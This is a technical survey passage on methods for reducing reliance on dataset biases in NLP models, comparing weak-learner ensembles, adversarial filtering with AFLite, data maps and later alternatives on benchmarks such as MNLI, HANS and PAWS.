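### What weak learners pick up

To test whether models learn biases early, Utama and colleagues added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training examples. In the most biased version, the digit matched the true label in 90% of those cases. They then tested BERT throughout training on one set where the digit was always right and another where it was always wrong. Early in training, accuracy was about 100% on the first set and almost zero on the second. The effect was weaker when the digit was right less often in the training data. A digit is a much simpler clue than most natural biases, so the experiment shows that BERT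 learns a very easy shortcut first, but not that everything it learns first is a shortcut.

They also trained ten weak learners on ordinary MNLI with different random samples. These scored 79–85% on examples that a simple overlap classifier gets right and 56–59% on the rest. They scored 72–77% on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right and 48–50% on the rest. The weak learners therefore relied on both standard biases fairly consistently, although one run learned nothing and guessed at random. But even the lower scores are well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the weak learners must also have learned other biases or part of the task.

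Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence, and 86% fit two known biases. In 43% of the examples, TinyBERT predicted "contradiction" for a hypothesis containing a negation. One such hypothesis was "Nothing can explain the stunning logical inconsistencies in this book". Its premise asks what explains the inconsistencies, and the pair is labelled "entailment". In another 43%, TinyBERT predicted "entailment" for a pair with at least five words in common.

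That figure should be read with some caution, because the researchers were looking for these two biases and do not report how common the same features are in MNLI overall. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" seemed to lead to predictions of contradiction, but did not pursue this. TinyBERT's results on HANS are clearer evidence, since it was right on 99.8% of entailed pairs and 0.4% of non-entailed ones, which means it almost always followed the overlap rule.

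### Results with named and unnamed biases

Utama and colleagues used their weak learner with three training objectives: reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularisation. In confidence regularisation, an ordinarily trained "teacher" model assigns probabilities to each example's possible labels. The method then makes these probabilities more even where the weak learner is confident and right, and trains the main model to match them. The main model still learns from biased examples, but makes less confident predictions on them.

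They tested the QQP models on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. The table reports accuracy for MNLI and HANS and F1 scores for the rest. "Named" means the developer described the overlap bias, and "found" means the weak learner had to find it.

| Training objective | Bias | MNLI | HANS | QQP, duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
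|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.5 | 61.5 | 87.9 | 48.7 | 17.6 |
| Reweighting | named | 83.5 | 69.2 | 85.5 | 49.7 | 51.2 |
| Reweighting | found | 81.4 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| Product of experts | named | 82.9 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 50.3 | 61.2 |
| Product of experts | found | 80.7 | 68.5 | 77.4 | 44.1 | 69.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | named | 84.5 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 49.0 | 30.9 |
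| Confidence regularisation | found | 83.9 | 67.7 | 83.9 | 49.2 | 33.1 |

On HANS, the product reaches 68.5% with the weak learner and 67.9% with the named bias, a small difference given how much scores vary between runs. The named-bias figures for MNLI and HANS come from earlier papers, so the runs are not matched.

On PAWS, the weak learner gives larger gains on non-duplicates than the named bias does, but it also causes larger losses elsewhere. With reweighting, the F1 score for duplicates falls by 12 points on ordinary QQP and by 5 on PAWS. Some of the gain therefore comes from answering "non-duplicate" more often. Confidence regularisation loses little on QQP but gains much less on PAWS.

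The main argument for training without naming a bias is that it may weaken several biases at once. To test this, Utama and colleagues trained models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and evaluated them on four other NLI datasets. Training against a named overlap bias raised accuracy on two of them and lowered it on the other two, for an average gain of 0.4 points. Using the weak learner instead raised accuracy on all four, by an average of 1.1 points, but most of that average comes from a 3-point gain on SICK.

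### The two halves of HANS

As in the named-bias experiments, the product of experts raises accuracy on one half of HANS and lowers it on the other. Sanh and colleagues report the halves separately, and the overall column below is the mean of the two. The last column gives accuracy on MNLI-hard, the MNLI counterpart of SNLI-hard.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall | MNLI-hard |
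|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| TinyBERT, the weak learner | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| BERT, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

The product raises accuracy on non-entailed pairs by 29.7 points and lowers it on entailed pairs by 17.0. The net gain is half the difference, or about 6.3 points. Reporting only the non-entailed half would make the improvement look almost five times as large.

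The product did not improve accuracy on MNLI-hard, even though many of the weak learner's errors involved negation. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, the product lowered accuracy on SNLI-hard from 81.2% to 78.1%, whereas the hypothesis-only product of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had raised it by almost two points. The weak learner did help on the balanced version of FEVER, raising accuracy from 55.1% to 60.0%, but the named-bias product had gained about ten points there. If hiding one part of the input is enough to isolate a bias, a developer is better off naming that bias than relying on a weak learner to find it.

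### Recovering in-distribution accuracy

A weak model picks up more than one bias, so more of the training examples get less weight. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, product of experts lowered MNLI accuracy by 3.8 points with a weak model and by 1.6 points with a bias specified in advance.

Their remedy is annealing, which gradually reduces the weak learner's influence during training. At step *t* of *T*, they raise the weak learner's probabilities to a power α_t and rescale them to sum to one:

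α_t = 1 − t(1 − a)/T

The power starts at 1 and falls linearly to a minimum value *a*. Unlike the learned-mixin's power, it is the same for every example. With *a* = 0.8, the value used in the main experiments, probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) become about (0.73, 0.14, 0.14). Under reweighting, an example whose true label is the first one then counts for 27% of its normal weight instead of 20%.

With the product, this small change raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS from 68.5% to 66.8%. With reweighting, both improved, to 82.3% and 69.7%. Lower values of *a* reduced the scores on PAWS, and at *a* = 0, where the loss becomes an ordinary one by the end of training, the model returned to its baseline. The main model can evidently pick up the shortcut late in training, so a developer can't simply switch to an ordinary loss once the model has learned the task.

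Sanh and colleagues keep the weak learner's influence constant and add the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the product loss:

loss = product loss + 0.3 × ordinary loss

This recovered about two of the three points that the product had lost on MNLI. The overall HANS score fell by less than a point, but accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell by 15 points. Raising the weight of the ordinary loss moves the model further in the same direction.

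For question answering, the mixed loss did better than the product alone on both SQuAD and Adversarial SQuAD. On SQuAD, the product alone lowered F1 from 88.7 to 83.1, and the mixed loss raised it to 86.5. On Adversarial SQuAD's strongest distractors, the scores were 54.0 with ordinary training, 54.9 with the product and 56.8 with the mixed loss. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the weak learner had picked up useful information on this task, which the product alone discouraged the main model from learning.

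### Training both models together

In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues tried to reuse their earlier two-stage procedure with a small general model in place of the bias-only model. Performance was always poor and sometimes close to random guessing. They had picked small models that do well on their own, and they think these models had learned much more than the bias, so training steered the main model away from valid ways of solving the task.

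The mixed-capacity ensemble trains a small model and a large model together. Its training loss is the loss of their combined prediction plus 0.2 times the small model's loss. The added term encourages the ensemble to capture simple patterns with the small model and use the large model for what the small one cannot represent.

The large model could still learn the simple patterns. To discourage this, at every training step the method fits a separate classifier to each model's outputs, so that each predicts the label as well as it can, and multiplies the two classifiers' predictions. If both models' outputs contain the same clue, the product counts it twice and becomes overconfident. Training can lower the loss by removing the clue from one model's outputs. This pushes the two models' outputs towards independence given the label, the assumption from which the product of experts follows.

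The method receives no description of the bias. For MNLI, the small model compares the words of the two sentences but ignores their order. BERT's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 77.6% on MNLI-hard and from 61.0% to 64.4% on HANS, but fell by one point on ordinary MNLI. Using a hypothesis-only model, which targets a bias named in advance, gave a higher accuracy on MNLI-hard (79.8%) but only 62.2% on HANS, and lowered ordinary accuracy to 76.9%. Here the method without a named bias weakens two biases in the same model, though neither by much.

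The gains were larger for questions about images. On VQA-CP, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 66.1%, compared with 70.3% for a model given the question-type bias in advance. Without the independence step, accuracy fell to 37.3%. Clark and colleagues also used the small model to rule out answers it gave almost no probability, which keeps legitimate simple patterns like the one for "How many" questions. This raised accuracy to 68.4%.

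### A separate detector for each label

A weak learner can also treat an unbiased example as biased. *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) traces this partly to the requirement that the learner's class probabilities sum to one. For example, a neutral sentence pair may have no negation and little word overlap. The weak learner then finds no sign of contradiction or entailment, so it can become confident in "neutral" by elimination. The training objective discounts the pair as a result, even though the pair contains no shortcut to the right label.

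Their solution is to train a separate TinyBERT, called a bias expert, for each label. One distinguishes contradiction from the other labels, and the other two do the same for entailment and neutral. All three can give a low score to the same pair. Rescaling turns three equally low scores into equal probabilities, so the pair keeps its ordinary influence on training.

The experts are trained with the help of an ordinary weak learner, without being given a description of the bias. Each expert gives more weight to examples of its own label that are easy for the weak learner, and to examples of other labels that are hard for the weak learner. The experts' combined predictions then enter the same mixed loss that Sanh and colleagues use.

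Jeon and colleagues report 72.6% on HANS with their full method, 70.0% with separate experts alone, and 67.9% with neither the separate experts nor the extra weighting. Compared with using neither, the full method raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 41.4% to 51.8%, but lowered it by one point on entailed pairs and 0.4 points on MNLI.

On non-entailed pairs, the model scored 83.7% for the general overlap rule but 26.4% for the subsequence version, so it still follows that version most of the time. Splitting the task cannot help on PAWS, which has only two labels. The score there was 58.1%, against 57.4% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

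### Predicting whether the main model will succeed

In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) apply the idea to social bias. Their second model, a success detector, takes the main model's internal representation of an example and predicts whether the main model will label it correctly, rather than predicting the task label itself. If the detector is confident and correct, they assume that the main model is using a simple feature and reduce the example's weight with a focal loss. Training the detector does not change the main model's representation.

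BLIND was tested without any information about race or gender on two tasks: predicting the sentiment of tweets, with African American English as a proxy for race, and predicting occupations from biographies. For tweets, it reduced the gap between groups in the share of each label's examples that BERT correctly identified from 0.267 to 0.240, while accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.1%. A version given the dialect labels reduced the gap to 0.124 at nearly the same accuracy. For occupations, the equivalent gap between men and women didn't shrink, but other measures of bias improved. Accuracy fell by almost four points.

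The detector may have learned little. Its accuracy was 76% on tweets and 85% on biographies, while the BLIND-trained main model was right on about 76% and 83% of test examples. A detector that always predicted success would therefore do nearly as well, if both were measured on similar data. BLIND penalised about 95% of the examples that the main model got right, but only 22–33% of those it got wrong, so it comes close to down-weighting whatever the main model already gets right. It does more than weaken training at random, since a control with random detector labels had no significant effect.

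### Damaged inputs and masked words

Two methods from 2025 change what the main model sees. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *FAIRFLOW*, train it to be undecided when the input is too damaged to support an answer. They damage examples in four ways:

- shuffling the words,
- dropping part or all of one sentence,
- using only the model's first few layers,
- setting most of the values in its internal representation to zero.

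An added loss pushes predictions on the damaged examples towards equal probabilities for all labels, and pushes predictions on intact examples away from them.

This method receives more guidance than a plain weak learner. For example, dropping the premise directly targets hypothesis-only bias. Shuffling may also help against overlap bias, because a model that ignores word order cannot be uncertain about a shuffled pair and confident about the intact one.

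With FairFlow, accuracy averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 rose from 59.7% to 64.9% on HANS and from 84.3% to 85.1% on MNLI, so there was no loss on MNLI to recover. In the paper's introduction, the claimed average gain is 10.2 points on stress tests, which are deliberately difficult versions of the test data. The gain in the main results is smaller, with averages of 64.7 for FairFlow, 60.1 for ordinary training and at least 58.7 for every other method.

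*DBR* looks for shortcuts in individual words. It measures how much each word contributes to a model's prediction and selects the words that contribute most. A small bias-only model then predicts the label from these words alone. The more confident this model is, the more likely the method is to mask the words during training. An extra loss term encourages the main model to make the same prediction with and without the masked words.

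DBR needs no list of suspect words, but it assumes that influential words are often shortcuts, which can be wrong. For example, "excellent" may decide the sentiment of a film review because of its meaning, and masking it removes evidence the model should use. DBR therefore masks words at random, with a probability that depends on the bias-only model's confidence. This worked better than always masking them.

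With DBR, BERT's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 77.0% to 78.8% on MNLI-hard, with no loss on MNLI. On PAWS, it rose from 33.5% to 41.8%, well below the 57.4% that Utama and colleagues reached with annealed reweighting. But accuracy on ordinary QQP fell by only 0.3 points with DBR, compared with almost six with annealed reweighting.

### When the weak learner misleads the main model

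A weak learner that is too strong can ruin the main model. Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners of up to 41.4 million parameters. The largest is right and confident on most examples, so the main model learns mainly from the weak learner's errors. The resulting model had learned roughly the reverse of the overlap rule. It scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs, the best result on that half, but only 3% on entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI, which is worse than guessing.

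Hard examples cause a different problem. When the weak learner makes a confident error, a shortcut may have pointed to the wrong label, but the example may also need difficult reasoning or be mislabeled. The product gives the example extra emphasis in all three cases. Under Utama and colleagues' selection rule, the weak learner gets 30–40% of unseen training examples wrong, and fewer than 10% of its predictions have a confidence of 0.9 or less. At least a fifth of the examples must therefore be confident errors, far more than the few hundred MNLI pairs known to break the overlap rule.

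Sanh and colleagues checked where TinyBERT's confident errors fall on a "data map", which plots examples by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training. The 10,000 clearest cases fell in the "hard-to-learn" region, where many examples are mislabelled. They still consider this region valuable because earlier work found that it helps models generalise. They do not report how many of TinyBERT's errors are due to wrong labels. When an example is mislabelled, the product pushes the main model towards the wrong answer harder than ordinary training would.

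The opposite problem is a dataset with almost no examples that contradict the bias. Sanh and colleagues inserted a label at the start of the hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI examples. When the label was correct in at least 60% of them, the product-trained model lost less accuracy than the ordinary one. As that share approached 100%, the product-trained model's accuracy dropped too, because the main model had very few errors to learn from. If the inserted label is correct 99% of the time, only 200 examples contradict it, about as many as the MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule.

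## Filtering out easy examples without naming the bias

A developer can also use a weak model, such as a simple classifier, to find easy examples, remove or replace them, and then train the main model on the resulting dataset with an ordinary loss. This is called adversarial filtering. Researchers first used it to build new datasets that models could not solve using shortcuts, and later to clean existing ones.

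### From SWAG to WinoGrande

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used adversarial filtering to build *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman sits down at a piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Most right endings come from real captions, while a language model writes the wrong ones. Machine-written text has its own style, so a classifier might pick out the right ending without considering the context.

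To prevent this, the researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each context and used nine of them at a time. In each round they trained a classifier on a random 80% of the questions and ran it on the other 20%. For each of those, they replaced two endings that the classifier had easily identified as wrong with two that it rated more plausible. The classifier combined four models limited to features of style, such as sentence length and the pattern of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the endings.

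People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models of the time scored less than 60%, but BERT soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words in those endings were also shuffled. Guessing gives 25%. The filter had removed the stylistic clues that its own four models could detect, but left others that BERT, a stronger model, could still use.

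Filtering with BERT did not fix the dataset. BERT's accuracy on the original language model's endings levelled off at about 75%, because even the most convincing ones differed too much from human writing. When the endings came from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The researchers built HellaSwag with these stronger models, and BERT-large scored 47.3% on it, compared with 95.6% for people.

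This form of filtering needs a large supply of replacement answers, which most datasets lack. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras et al., 2019) therefore introduced AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which deletes whole examples. Workers wrote the WinoGrande dataset's fill-in-the-blank questions in near-identical pairs. In one pair, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer. Of 77,000 questions, 53,000 passed a check by other workers, and AFLite cut these to 12,282.

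One of the sentence pairs that AFLite removed is about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" (or "dull" in the second sentence). A model can work out what "them" refers to by matching the positive word to the thing the monkey loved. No single word in either sentence reveals the answer, so a filter based on word statistics would probably miss the pattern.

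Sakaguchi and colleagues also grouped the questions by answer and compared the two groups' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent inputs. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Random deletion reduced it from 2.53 to 2.51, a filter based on word statistics to 2.42, and AFLite to 0.12. AFLite selects examples using these same embeddings, so the large drop confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but not that all the patterns it removed were spurious. AFLite can also delete one twin and keep the other. About a third of the remaining questions have no twin, so they lose the protection of having the same words lead to both answers.

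### AFLite step by step

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* applies AFLite to existing datasets. For SNLI, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the training data, then set that 10% aside. This is the warm-up model.
2. Run all the other examples through the warm-up model and store their embeddings from the last layer before the output. These stay fixed from now on.
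3. Pick 50,000 examples at random, train a linear classifier to predict their labels from their embeddings, and use it to label the remaining examples. Repeat this 64 times with new random partitions.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
5. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but keep any that score below 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a size chosen in advance.

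The large model trains only once, and the classifiers that train in every pass are cheap.

A made-up dataset of eight sentence pairs shows how a pass of AFLite works. In each pass, AFLite randomly splits the pairs 12 times, each time training a linear classifier on four pairs and using it to label the other four. In the first pass, each pair happens to be held out six times. AFLite can remove up to two pairs per pass, and the removal threshold is 0.75.

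| Pair | First pass: correct | Score | Second pass: correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, contradiction with "not" | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | removed | – |
| B, contradiction with "not" | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | removed | – |
| C, contradiction with "not" | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| D, no "not" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| E, no "not" | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| F, no "not" | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
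| G, no "not" | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| H, neutral with "not" | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Three pairs reach the threshold in the first pass, but AFLite removes only A and B. In the second pass, "not" occurs in one contradiction pair and one neutral pair, so it no longer indicates the label. The score for C drops to 0.50. No pair reaches 0.75, so the algorithm stops.

If AFLite had removed every pair above the threshold at once, it would also have removed C. "Not" would then have appeared only in a neutral pair, which is the reversed bias that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. Removing examples in slices reduces this risk.

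### What AFLite tries to minimise

The quantity behind the algorithm is representation bias. For a dataset *S*, embeddings Φ and a family of classifiers *M*, it is the average accuracy that these classifiers reach on a held-out part *T* after training on the rest of *S*:

R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [accuracy on T after training on S without T]

The ideal filter would find the subset of at least *n* examples with the lowest representation bias. This is intractable because the average runs over every possible choice of *T* and the search runs over every possible subset *S*. There are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 examples out of 100. For a subset of SNLI, the number of choices has more than 100,000 digits.

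Rearranging the sum solves the first problem. If the held-out parts all have the same size and are equally likely, then

R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) · Σ_i p(i)

where |S| is the number of examples and p(i) is the probability that a classifier labels example *i* correctly when it is held out. The representation bias is therefore the mean predictability score, which AFLite can estimate from 64 random partitions. In the made-up dataset, it falls from 29/48, or 0.60, to 10/24, or 0.42.

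The second problem remains, because removing an example changes the scores of others, as happened to C. AFLite repeatedly removes the most predictable examples and recalculates the scores, but this does not guarantee the best subset. Repeating the passes does help. RoBERTa scored 62.6% on the SNLI data that AFLite kept, but 72.1% on a subset of the same size that a single model selected in one pass.

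Low representation bias is only desirable if the linear classifiers can use the shortcuts but can't do the task. The researchers created a synthetic dataset that meets this condition. Its points lie in concentric rings, which a straight line cannot separate, and 75% of them have extra features that reveal their class. On the version with the widest gap between rings, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance, while a non-linear classifier's fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

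This condition is doubtful for SNLI. The embeddings come from the last layer of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the task, and the model computes its answers from that layer. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings can therefore use much of what RoBERTa has learned, including knowledge of entailment. An example may be predictable because it contains a shortcut or because the embeddings encode how its two sentences are related.

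### Training on a third of SNLI

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* compares RoBERTa-large models trained on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on 182,000 selected by AFLite, and on 182,000 chosen at random. The results are averages over five runs. The HANS figures cover only non-entailed pairs.

| Test | All data | AFLite | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, word overlap | 88.4% | 94.1% | 56.6% |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% | 46.3% | 19.6% |
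| HANS, constituent | 21.7% | 38.5% | 13.8% |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% | 79.1% | 68.4% |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Random deletion lowered all three HANS scores, so the gains come from AFLite's choice of examples to remove, not from the smaller dataset. The constituent result is the least certain, because its standard deviation across the filtered runs was 15.2 points.

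However, without scores for entailed pairs, these figures can't show how much of the gain comes from answering "entailment" less often. The filtered data has many more neutral examples than contradictions, and a model that simply answered "neutral" more often would also improve on this half of HANS. In the earlier product-of-experts experiments, large gains on non-entailed pairs came with losses on entailed ones.

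Filtering made little difference on most of the other tests. Accuracy rose slightly on logic and word meaning, and fell from 73.5% to 72.0% on stress tests with distracting additions. It also fell from 72.6% to 69.9% on predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom). This drop is larger than the variation between runs and involves the kind of sentence structure that HANS tests. Random deletion did better than AFLite on world knowledge.

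A model trained first on the filtered data was also more accurate on Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool a model. After further training on each of the dataset's three rounds, its accuracy was 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8%, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for a model trained first on all of SNLI.

Filtering can also remove too much. On a set of difficult photographs, an image classifier trained on the 40% of images that AFLite kept scored 10.4%. It scored 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full dataset.

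### The 30-point drop on filtered SNLI

The best-known AFLite result is a drop in RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI from 92.6% to 62.6%. This drop comes from a stricter version of the filter that leaves 92,000 training examples and also filters the evaluation data. The second score is therefore for a harder test. Removing questions that are easy for a model lowers its score even if the model does not change.

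A RoBERTa model trained on 92,000 random examples scored 88.3% on ordinary SNLI, so having less data lowers accuracy by about four points. A developer would have to train on the filtered data and test on ordinary data to find how much AFLite's selection lowers accuracy, because the 30-point drop does not measure this.

The drop does show that AFLite finds examples that are easy for models in general. When a much older model supplied the embeddings, RoBERTa's accuracy still fell to 78.9%. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter weakens this bias without anyone having to specify it. But 48.5% is still well above the third expected from random guessing. Some of the gap could come from the larger share of neutral pairs, and some from bias that the filter missed.

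Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite removes examples that are simply easy, a possibility the paper acknowledges. One removed pair has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". A model needs to learn this inference, even if word overlap gives the same answer.

Some of the retained pairs have debatable labels. One has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium", the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" and the label "neutral", though many readers would choose "entailment". Unclear or incorrect labels may therefore explain part of the drop in human accuracy.

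Filtering also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on two other datasets, almost certainly from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The paper's prose gives 66.2% as the MNLI score, but its table lists it under QNLI. The table's row labels appear to be swapped, because *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) reports 90.2% for MNLI and 93.7% for QNLI with the same model, close to the scores before filtering.

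### Data maps

AFLite scores an example by how well other examples predict its label. Swayamdipta and colleagues instead track how a model's prediction for an example changes while the model trains on it. After each epoch, they record the probability that the model gives to the true label. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

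confidence: μ_i = (1/E) · Σ_e p_e(y_i | x_i)

variability: σ_i = √[(1/E) · Σ_e (p_e(y_i | x_i) − μ_i)²]

Here *E* is the number of epochs, and p_e is the model's probability after epoch *e*. A data map plots one measure against the other and has three main regions. The made-up probabilities below illustrate these regions.

| Region | Probability of the true label over four epochs | Confidence | Variability |
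|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Most examples are easy to learn. An example is "ambiguous" if the model's predictions for it fluctuate during training, even if the sentence itself is clear. Making the map still requires training on the full dataset once.

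The researchers then trained new RoBERTa-large models on different thirds of WinoGrande. They tested the models on WinoGrande's validation questions, which AFLite had already filtered, and on the original Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems.

| Training data | WinoGrande validation | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
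| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third selected by AFLite | 76.8% | 86.6% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

The ambiguous third did best of the subsets on both tests, but it beat the full data on the Winograd problems by only 1.6 points, or about four problems. The gains on other datasets were also small. Training on the ambiguous third of SNLI instead of the full dataset raised accuracy from 61.8% to 63.5% on NLI Diagnostics and from 92.0% to 92.2% on SNLI's own test set. Training on the ambiguous third of QNLI raised accuracy on Adversarial SQuAD from 81.7% to 83.9%, while a random third lowered it to 78.3%.

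Training still needs some easy examples. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, performed at chance, although training on random subsets of the same size succeeded. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples was enough to make training succeed, but replacing too much of it lowered accuracy again.

To find labelling errors in the hard-to-learn region, the researchers flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples from the model's confidence on them. On the original datasets, this classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI examples. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset. In SNLI, 76% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or too ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unflagged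 ones. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

A filter that keeps the examples a model gets wrong will tend to keep mislabeled ones. If all 15,000 flagged SNLI examples were among the 92,000 that strict AFLite retains, they would make up about a sixth of the filtered dataset. Selecting ambiguous examples reduces this problem because it favors examples with high variability, and a mislabeled example has low variability when the model consistently rejects its label.

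### Are filtered test sets fair?

A test built from one model's mistakes may be especially hard for that model. Phang, Chen and colleagues examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 pretrained models and four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI. They ran AFLite with embeddings from each model in turn, then tested all 18 models on the validation examples that remained.

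Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for nearly all models. Most models scored 80–90% on ordinary MNLI, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. But almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when tested on data it had filtered itself, and none moved up. The ranking of the other models also depended on which model did the filtering.

A strong model can be penalized on data it was used to filter and still score highest. This could have happened with BERT-large, which outscored the other models tested on HellaSwag even though it was used to filter that dataset, and with RoBERTa, which stayed ahead of BERT on the SNLI data it was used to filter. Both were already the strongest models in their comparisons. A penalty is easier to see with 18 models, many of them close in ability.

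Phang and colleagues also found that stronger filtering models leave more examples on which human annotators disagreed. The examples removed in the first pass, often more than half the dataset, had consistently high agreement. A comparison of models on the remaining data therefore depends heavily on the most contentious labels.

They partly defend the method. Unstable rankings are expected when a test is so hard that most models score close to chance, and contentious examples can be useful if the test scores models on the whole distribution of human answers instead of one majority label. Combining several filtering models might spread the penalty more evenly, but it would take more computation and would not solve the problem of disagreement. In the meantime, they recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure a dataset's difficulty.

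These objections concern filtered test sets. A developer who filters only the training data and tests on HANS avoids the unfair ranking, but may still train on a larger share of contentious labels.

### Hiding biases or amplifying them

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) object to filtering for a different reason. They argue that no filter removes every bias, and that the subtle ones that remain are harder to find and study. A model may score well on a filtered dataset without becoming any better at ignoring biases. Instead of filtering, they propose evaluating models by training them only on biased examples and testing them on bias-conflicting ones.

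One of their ways to separate the two kinds of example is to group a dataset's embeddings into ten clusters. They treat an example as bias-conflicting if its label is not the most common one in its cluster. They then remove these examples from the training data, which leaves 79% of MNLI. The table gives results for RoBERTa-large. The last entry under "Ordinary MNLI" is an average over three ways of selecting biased examples.

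| Training data | Ordinary MNLI | Bias-conflicting MNLI | HANS, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Biased 79% | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

The model trained on biased examples loses only two points on ordinary MNLI, so the difference would hardly show on the usual test set. Some of the 21-point drop on bias-conflicting examples could come from wrong labels, since a mislabelled example is likely to differ from its neighbours. Wrong labels can't explain the result on HANS, whose templates determine the labels.

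The same method produced a drop from 44.3% to 12.3% on Adversarial NLI, which was designed to have fewer biased examples. This supports the claim that exploitable patterns remain after efforts to remove them. The result does not directly test AFLite, because Adversarial NLI used a different procedure.

Existing remedies hardly helped in this setting. Reweighting with Utama and colleagues' weak learner raised accuracy on bias-conflicting MNLI from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on the most ambiguous third of the biased data raised it to 51.4%. Both methods give more influence to unusual examples already in the training data, but here the researchers had removed most of the useful ones. Restoring 20% of the bias-conflicting examples closed about half the gap, but restoring 70% did not fully close it.

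Reif and Schwartz acknowledge that most real datasets contain at least some counterexamples, so their setting is deliberately extreme. They do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose, and present their splits as an addition to ordinary benchmarks. Their proposal is therefore compatible with using AFLite to prepare training data. The disagreement is over whether a filtered benchmark is a good test of robustness.

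### Recent alternatives to deletion

Some newer methods try to identify spurious features without deleting the examples that contain them. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and Ren (2025) criticise approaches that filter features on the assumption that biases are simple. They observe that examples affected by a spurious feature tend to be scattered in a model's internal representation. Their method uses this scattering to detect the feature, then trains a transformation that removes its influence. On image and text benchmarks, they report a gain of more than 20% over ordinary training in worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst.

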